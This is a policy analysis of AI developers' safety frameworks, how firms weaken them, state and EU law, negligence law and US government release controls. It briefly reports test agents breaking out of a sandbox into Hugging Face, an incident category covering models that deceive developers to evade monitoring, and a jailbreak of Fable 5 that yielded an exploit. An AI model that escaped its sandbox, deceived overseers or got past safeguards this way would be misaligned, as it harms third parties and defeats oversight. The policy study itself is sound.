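OpenAI's explanation is the better of the two. The White House promises it had signed covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and OpenAI already offered stronger models than GPT-4.1. Google's explanation depends on having labeled the release experimental, but people who wanted to misuse Gemini 2.5 Pro could do so in March regardless of the label.

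xAI is harder to excuse. Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its draft framework to share test results. The draft also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final framework, which xAI published in August, did not include the thresholds.

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, it still had not published a framework in June 2026. Two months later it published the weights of GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models for hacking.

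### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and many companies modelled theirs on it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Until February 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

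Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company will do some things whatever its competitors do, such as keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. More demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

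Anthropic added two documents. One is a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". The other is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If that judgement relies heavily on how risky competitors' models are, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

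Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. It has not promised to delay in a close race where even one competitor has failed to contain the risk.

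Anthropic's stated reason is a *collective action problem*, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but a company that is careful alone loses out. It argues that if it paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

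*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, describes another argument for the change. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic into expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to reach that finding.

Many critics saw a broken promise. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They think a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they worry that other companies will drop their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. But they concluded that honesty about the company's limits was better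 than a promise it would not keep.

The collective action problem is real, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The old policy already had an exception for careless competitors, so Anthropic could have kept its promise until it needed the exception. The main loss is the old default, under which Anthropic had to keep its safeguards in place unless it had evidence that a competitor was careless. Now it has to delay only if it has evidence that its competitors are careful or far behind. Evidence of either kind is hard to get in a secretive industry, so the default will often apply.

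Anthropic had published three more versions by 26 May. In July, the Future of Life Institute was still asking it to restore the pause commitment.

### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by weakening it first. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Of these, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document. This percentage excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added.

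Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own account, such as a list of changes or a blog post. For 64% of the changes, the company either omitted the change or described it too vaguely to show what had happened. Companies omitted 30% of the changes entirely. They failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments but only 52% of the strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

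OpenAI committed in its first framework to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version left outside testing to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not include this among the twelve items in its list of changes. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research. It removed the doubling criterion and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

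Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length, but Zhu found 86 significant changes in it and could not properly identify 58 of them from the explanation. The company had published marked-up copies of several smaller revisions, but not of this one.

Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases alone, and AI models did the first pass and the independent checks, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. The figures also don't show that anyone meant to hide anything, since staff may find new commitments more interesting to write about than deleted ones.

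### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic is not the only developer whose safeguards depend on what others do.

| Developer and version | When the clause applies | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Relax its own safeguards, if it announces this, stays stricter than the rival and does not meaningfully increase overall risk |
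| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while making the case for regulation to the US government |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic has no clear lead, and some rivals lack strong safeguards | Go ahead without meeting its recommendations for the industry |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model adds little risk compared with rivals' models | Count this in favour of release |
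| Meta, version 1.1 | The model is not the only way to carry out the attack in question | Treat the threshold as not reached |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest because it requires several conditions, of which a rival's carelessness is only the first. Google DeepMind gives no method for comparing risks. Anthropic's exception has broadened with each major version of its policy. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

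The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, defends such clauses by arguing that fixed thresholds would put careful developers at a disadvantage. But the clauses can also let companies lower their standards together. Suppose two companies each promise to be at least as careful as the other. If the first cuts its testing from six weeks to four, the second may do the same, and it may follow again if the first later cuts to two weeks. Both would then test for a third as long as before, even though the second company had kept its promise throughout.

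### When does a norm hold?

A company that cares only about money will keep to a norm if the chance of being caught breaking it, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain from breaking it. As an invented example, suppose the developer of a model called Heron could earn an extra $20 million by skipping the last round of tests and releasing the model two weeks early, but would lose $100 million in contracts and goodwill if outsiders found out.

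| Situation | Gain from skipping | Chance of being caught | Cost if caught | Expected cost | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside can check | $20 million | 10% | $100 million | $10 million | Skips the tests |
| An auditor looks at the records | $20 million | 50% | $100 million | $50 million | Runs the tests |
| A rival is also about to launch | $60 million | 50% | $100 million | $50 million | Skips the tests |
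| A large customer also insists on the tests | $60 million | 50% | $200 million | $100 million | Runs the tests |
| All rivals skip the tests, and customers stop insisting | $60 million | 50% | $40 million | $20 million | Skips the tests |

The company's third option is to change its policy. If announcing that it no longer runs these tests would cost $15 million in bad publicity, that is cheaper than giving up $20 million in sales or facing an expected loss of $50 million. This may be why weakened promises are easier to find than clearly broken ones.

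Real companies are less calculating than this. Many employees believe in the norms and would follow them even if nobody could find out, which discourages skipping them as an extra penalty would. An accident could also harm a company far more than bad publicity would.

Competition gives a company more to gain from skipping a practice, as in Anthropic's argument about pausing alone. It can also make being caught less damaging, because a company attracts less blame for dropping a practice that its rivals have dropped too.

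Publicity makes companies more likely to be caught breaking their own norms, but the effect varies greatly from norm to norm. Outsiders notice a missing system card within days but may never hear of a skipped internal test. Companies seem to care about their grades. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five of them answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in its winter 2025 edition. But the large AI companies all scored near the middle of the transparency index, and Wan and colleagues suspect that the companies want to avoid an embarrassing score and gain little from an excellent one.

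Auditors could make hidden lapses easier to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that they need secure access to companies' unpublished information, because without it they can only compare public documents with each other. In early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

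Customers can encourage companies to keep their norms or to drop them. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored well above the others on transparency, perhaps because business customers ask for documents before they buy. But the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping two of its limits on military use, which made those limits harder to keep.

Employees know about lapses that outsiders can't see, and a company has to replace those who leave. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reported in its newsletter that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports,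 had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its pause over Astra supports the claim about slowing down, but one case isn't enough to tell how often the company should have slowed down and didn't.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Some of them want AI development to go faster, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to pause. Anthropic already answers the charge of racing in its policy, where it argues that stopping alone would leave the lead to less careful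 developers. That argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which outsiders still have to judge largely from what the companies publish.

In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies. Their departure would make recruitment harder and draw attention to the problem, but it would also remove the people most likely to object to a skipped test or tell others about it.

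## How does a voluntary practice become a legal duty?

A company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but not a legal duty. A practice can become a duty in four ways. A legislature can copy it into a statute, or pass a law that refers to a code of good practice. A company can advertise the practice, which binds it under consumer law to do what it advertised. And a court hearing a negligence case can treat what most companies do as evidence of what a careful company would do. The last two routes need no new legislation because consumer law and negligence law predate AI.

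### Statutes that copy the practice

California's legislators openly copied a voluntary industry practice into law. They wrote in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, repeats this finding almost word for word.

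SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because the threshold is based on computing power, a company can tell before training whether its model will cross it. But a developer that trains more efficiently can build an equally capable model below the threshold, so a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

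SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework on ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its weights and the dangers of using a model internally. Because the developer must also follow the framework, the law firm Davis Polk considers SB 53 more than a disclosure law. But the legislature set no standard for what developers must commit to on these subjects, so a company that promises little in its framework has to do little to comply with it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk.

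The law also requires a report with each new frontier model, which can be a system card if it has the required contents. A large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

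New York started with a stricter law. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required yearly outside audits and banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version, signed in March 2026, dropped both provisions and adopted most of California's text, though some differences remain.

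| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI | Yes | No |
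| Registration with the state | No | At least every two years, with a fee |
| Can the regulator add requirements? | No similar general power | Yes |

New York has begun hiring staff to enforce its RAISE Act. Its new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Governor Hochul said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", which would go well beyond the Act's disclosure rules. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration and that large developers must register by 1 January.

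The fines are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and far less for the leading developers. A state could seek penalties for several violations at once, but the threat of publicity and an investigation probably matters more.

### An attack that nobody had to report

The first serious test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local.

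According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), California, New York and Illinois, which has passed a similar law, all define the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to produce this behaviour.

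The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the condition about the test's purpose was arguably met. The last condition is the hardest, because the break-in injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe. The developer must report only if all the conditions hold, but the state would often need a report to find out whether they do.

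An incident report would contain little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report events that change what outsiders know about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard, whether or not anyone has been hurt. They also point out that the rules on internal use create a bad incentive. A company must summarise the assessments it makes, but if the law sets no minimum, it can report less by assessing less.

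California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the break-in. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required audits and a way to shut models down. Audits might well have exposed OpenAI's weak monitoring of its tests, but it is much less certain that they would have done so in time, since the company's own staff saw warning signs and carried on.

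### A law that refers to a code

The European Union wrote broad duties into its AI Act and left the details to a code of practice. A model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

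The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter includes many practices that leading developers already followed, such as writing a safety framework and using outside evaluators. It also requires them to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, so a regulator sees more than the public does.

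Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. When the Commission sets a fine under the Act, it also takes into account any commitments the company has made under the Code.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, but it was still subject to the Act.

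The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to a report that month in The Next Web, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California could demand at most $1 million per violation.

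The break-ins during tests have raised the question of whether these powers cover a model still in the laboratory. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies about their testing. Some lawyers argued that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the law. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

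The lawyers' argument rests on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The main model that broke into Hugging Face fits that description well because OpenAI never intended to release it.

The stronger argument against applying the Act's pre-release exemption is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from the *development* of a systemic-risk model, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if all work before release were exempt. A weaker argument is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

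Article 55 probably covers tests of a model that the developer already sells or later releases. It is harder to apply to a research model that never leaves the company, however dangerous that model is. If the Commission loses on this point, the EU will have the same gap as California, and only new legislation could close it.

### Promises to consumers

Snapchat told its users that the pictures they sent would disappear, although no law required this. But recipients could easily save the pictures, and in 2014 Snapchat settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived its customers.

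The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce. Under the FTC's test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The agency generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

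Suppose a developer's website promises that child psychologists test every model before release, but the developer skips this test for its new chatbot. A state would have a good case that this was deceptive, since parents may have chosen the chatbot because of that promise. If the developer had instead skipped a promised test of whether the chatbot helps users make biological weapons, the state would struggle to show that the promise affected anyone's decision to subscribe. A statement such as "we take safety seriously" is too vague to enforce. If the developer openly withdrew its promise before anyone relied on it, it probably deceived nobody.

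Consumer law works best for the harms that customers worry about, which safety frameworks seldom cover. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The state doesn't need to find a customer who relied on the statement, but a developer has a defence if it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

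Florida brought such claims against OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

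These are allegations, and the deception claims will depend on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time. Calling a product "safe" can be an opinion or a factual claim, but it looks much more like a factual claim if the company's own tests had found a specific danger to teenagers. In a lawsuit, the states can demand those test results, which no outsider could get from a system card.

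The risk of such suits may also lead developers to promise less, because a company that publishes nothing about its tests is harder to accuse of misdescribing them. This is a reason to combine consumer law with a duty to publish.

### What a tugboat case means for safety tests

In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal up the American east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, so the tugs' owner could argue that it had followed the usual practice in its business.

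Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He accepted that common practice is usually careful practice, but he held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A radio receiver cost little, and a captain who had heard the forecast would have taken shelter.

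In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand put the idea as a formula. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the developer of Heron skips a $2 million test of whether the model can break out of a sandbox. If the test would have lowered the chance of a $500 million loss to other people by one percentage point, it was worth $5 million, and skipping it was negligent. If it would have lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, it was worth $500,000, and a careful company could have skipped it. Courts rarely have such exact figures, which is one reason they look at what other companies do.

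If most leading developers run the test, a victim can cite this as evidence that the danger was known and the test affordable. Heron's developer could still argue that Heron was different, for instance because it could not run code. If no other developer runs the test, the victim can cite *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that the whole industry was careless. So industry practice is strong evidence against a developer that does less than its rivals, but only moderate protection for one that does the same.

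The victim must also show that the missing test would have prevented the harm by finding the flaw and prompting the developer to act. This is difficult when the model was misused by a criminal who might otherwise have used another one. Many American courts also deny compensation for negligence when the victim lost only money and suffered no injury or property damage, so a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into may have a weaker claim than one would expect.

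Obeying SB 53 does not give a developer immunity. The statute provides that its duties apply in addition to those in other laws, so a victim can argue that a developer was careless even though it followed its framework exactly. This matters because the developer writes the framework itself.

Negligence law needs no list of tests, so it doesn't go out of date. But courts normally apply it only after someone has been hurt, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

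### Does a law freeze the practice it copies?

Critics of codification argue that it turns whatever the largest companies already do into the official standard. These companies know their own practices best, and they lobby. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that pressure from the technology industry had weakened SB 53. The codified practice may also be wrong. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

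New York's amendments are good evidence for this worry. The state had passed a law that required audits and limited dangerous releases, then dropped both provisions to match California. Three states also copied the same definition of an incident, so the Hugging Face break-in exposed the same problem in all of them. These laws have mainly frozen their own scope and definitions. Developers still write the frameworks and can change what they contain.

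Supporters of legislation argue that without a law, companies weaken their voluntary commitments. The public broadcaster KQED cites a warning from the Future of Life Institute that many leading developers are quietly retreating from their safety commitments. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, supports mandatory transparency partly because it holds developers to such commitments.

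SB 53 turns voluntary practices into legal duties only to a limited extent. It had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may also keep a voluntary policy separate from its legal framework. Anthropic published a framework for California's law in December 2025 and treated its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and OpenAI later wrote a separate document too. The law stops a company from quietly breaking the promises in its legal framework, but not from openly replacing them with weaker ones. It may even encourage weaker promises, since a company can more easily be fined for breaking a precise promise than a vague one.

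A fixed minimum would prevent more backsliding, but it would also lock in more of current practice. Schuett and colleagues suggest starting with broad principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies apply them, and writing more specific rules as everyone learns what works. California has adopted the principles but little of the close supervision. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

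*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends the law as a way to collect evidence. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, and if they wait, they leave the public exposed. Mandatory disclosure lets them learn before they decide. That is a fair defence of a first law, as long as the disclosures contain what lawmakers need to know. The confidential reports on internal use are promising, but lawmakers will learn little from the incident reports until the states widen the definition of an incident.

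New York's regulator can add reporting requirements without a new statute, so its law is less likely than California's to stay fixed, though the two laws share much of their text.

### Would a federal law replace the state laws?

The United States has no general federal law on AI. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts adding to the laws already passed. Meanwhile, the federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI.

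In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one through *preemption*, the rule that a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would do this, though two earlier attempts had failed (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026).

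*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the most relevant bill before Congress, would have licensed outside organisations assess whether the frameworks of very large developers are adequate. On this point it goes further than the states. California, for example, can fine a company for breaking its framework, but not for writing an inadequate one.

Anthropic has circulated a different proposal, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the proposal would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

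How much state law a federal law displaces depends on its wording. If Congress sets a minimum, the states can add to it. New York could keep its 72-hour reporting deadline, for example, because a company can both report to the state and undergo a federal assessment. If Congress instead bans state rules on the subject, those duties disappear even where they don't conflict with federal requirements. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict, and none of its provisions apply where federal law overrides them.

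A single national standard would spare companies from following several sets of rules, but the state laws are now so similar that the benefit would be modest. The drawbacks would depend on the quality of the federal law. If Congress copied the states' definition of an incident and banned states from adding to it, no state could fix the problem that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced in the next one.

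## How much say does the US government have over a release?

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. But in 2026 the US government tested models before launch, asked OpenAI to hold one back, and forced Anthropic to take two off the market.

### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to government testing in August 2024 with the Commerce Department unit that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*,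 describes how the White House pressed Meta to join them in June.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weakened safeguards or none, similar to the versions OpenAI uses in its own tests. The tests focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. CAISI can tell a developer about a problem, but the developer decides what to do about it.

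The public learns little from these tests. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that in June the White House, citing national security, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The testing continued, but the results stayed inside the government. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models that summer, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Americans can now read their government's view of those models but not of the American ones they are more likely to use. The reason may be that anyone can download the two Chinese models, so a report on them reveals little that outsiders couldn't find themselves, while a report on an unreleased American model might reveal trade secrets or an unfixed weakness.

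CAISI is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

### Executive Order 14409

On his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies give the government their safety test results. On 2 June 2026, after models such as Mythos Preview had shown how good AI was becoming at hacking, he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary review.

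A model that reaches a set threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, decides whether a model qualifies. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order if it were poor at hacking.

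The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports often wrongly describe this as 30 days before the public release. If the government got an imaginary model called Heron on 1 March, the first hospitals and banks could have it by 31 March. The public might wait much longer, because the order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and the public release.

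The developer and the government choose those partners together, whereas Anthropic picked the first Glasswing partners itself. Another part of the order directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, so government involvement could help the small defenders who have waited longest.

Section 3(c) rules out using the review to create a mandatory licence for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a summary for the public, contrasts this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". However, the clause covers only Section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and gives companies no right to enforce the order in court. The order therefore excludes this review as a legal basis for blocking a release, but it doesn't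 rule out blocking one on other grounds.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials went through it the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

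Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right also asked for publication, and notes that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the procedure or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a decision.

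### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

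The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said that evening it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

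Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. In its own tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The jailbreak had got past a safeguard, but Anthropic had deliberately set that safeguard to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety.

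Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, because a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere without one. The government might have known something about foreign hackers that made the finding more worrying, but it gave no such reason in the letter.

Talks continued for two weeks, partly around the G7 summit in France, after which Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Many Mythos partners, including those abroad, had to wait longer.

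In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, so the settlement slightly inconvenienced users everywhere. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, which makes the original suspension harder to justify.

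Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. These promises are still more voluntary than a statute, but breaking them could bring the controls back, and a safety framework carries no comparable penalty.

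### Export controls as a recall power

The government used its power over exports. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the directive's reference to "emerging and foundational technologies". The phrase matches the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which suggests the Commerce Department relied on that law.

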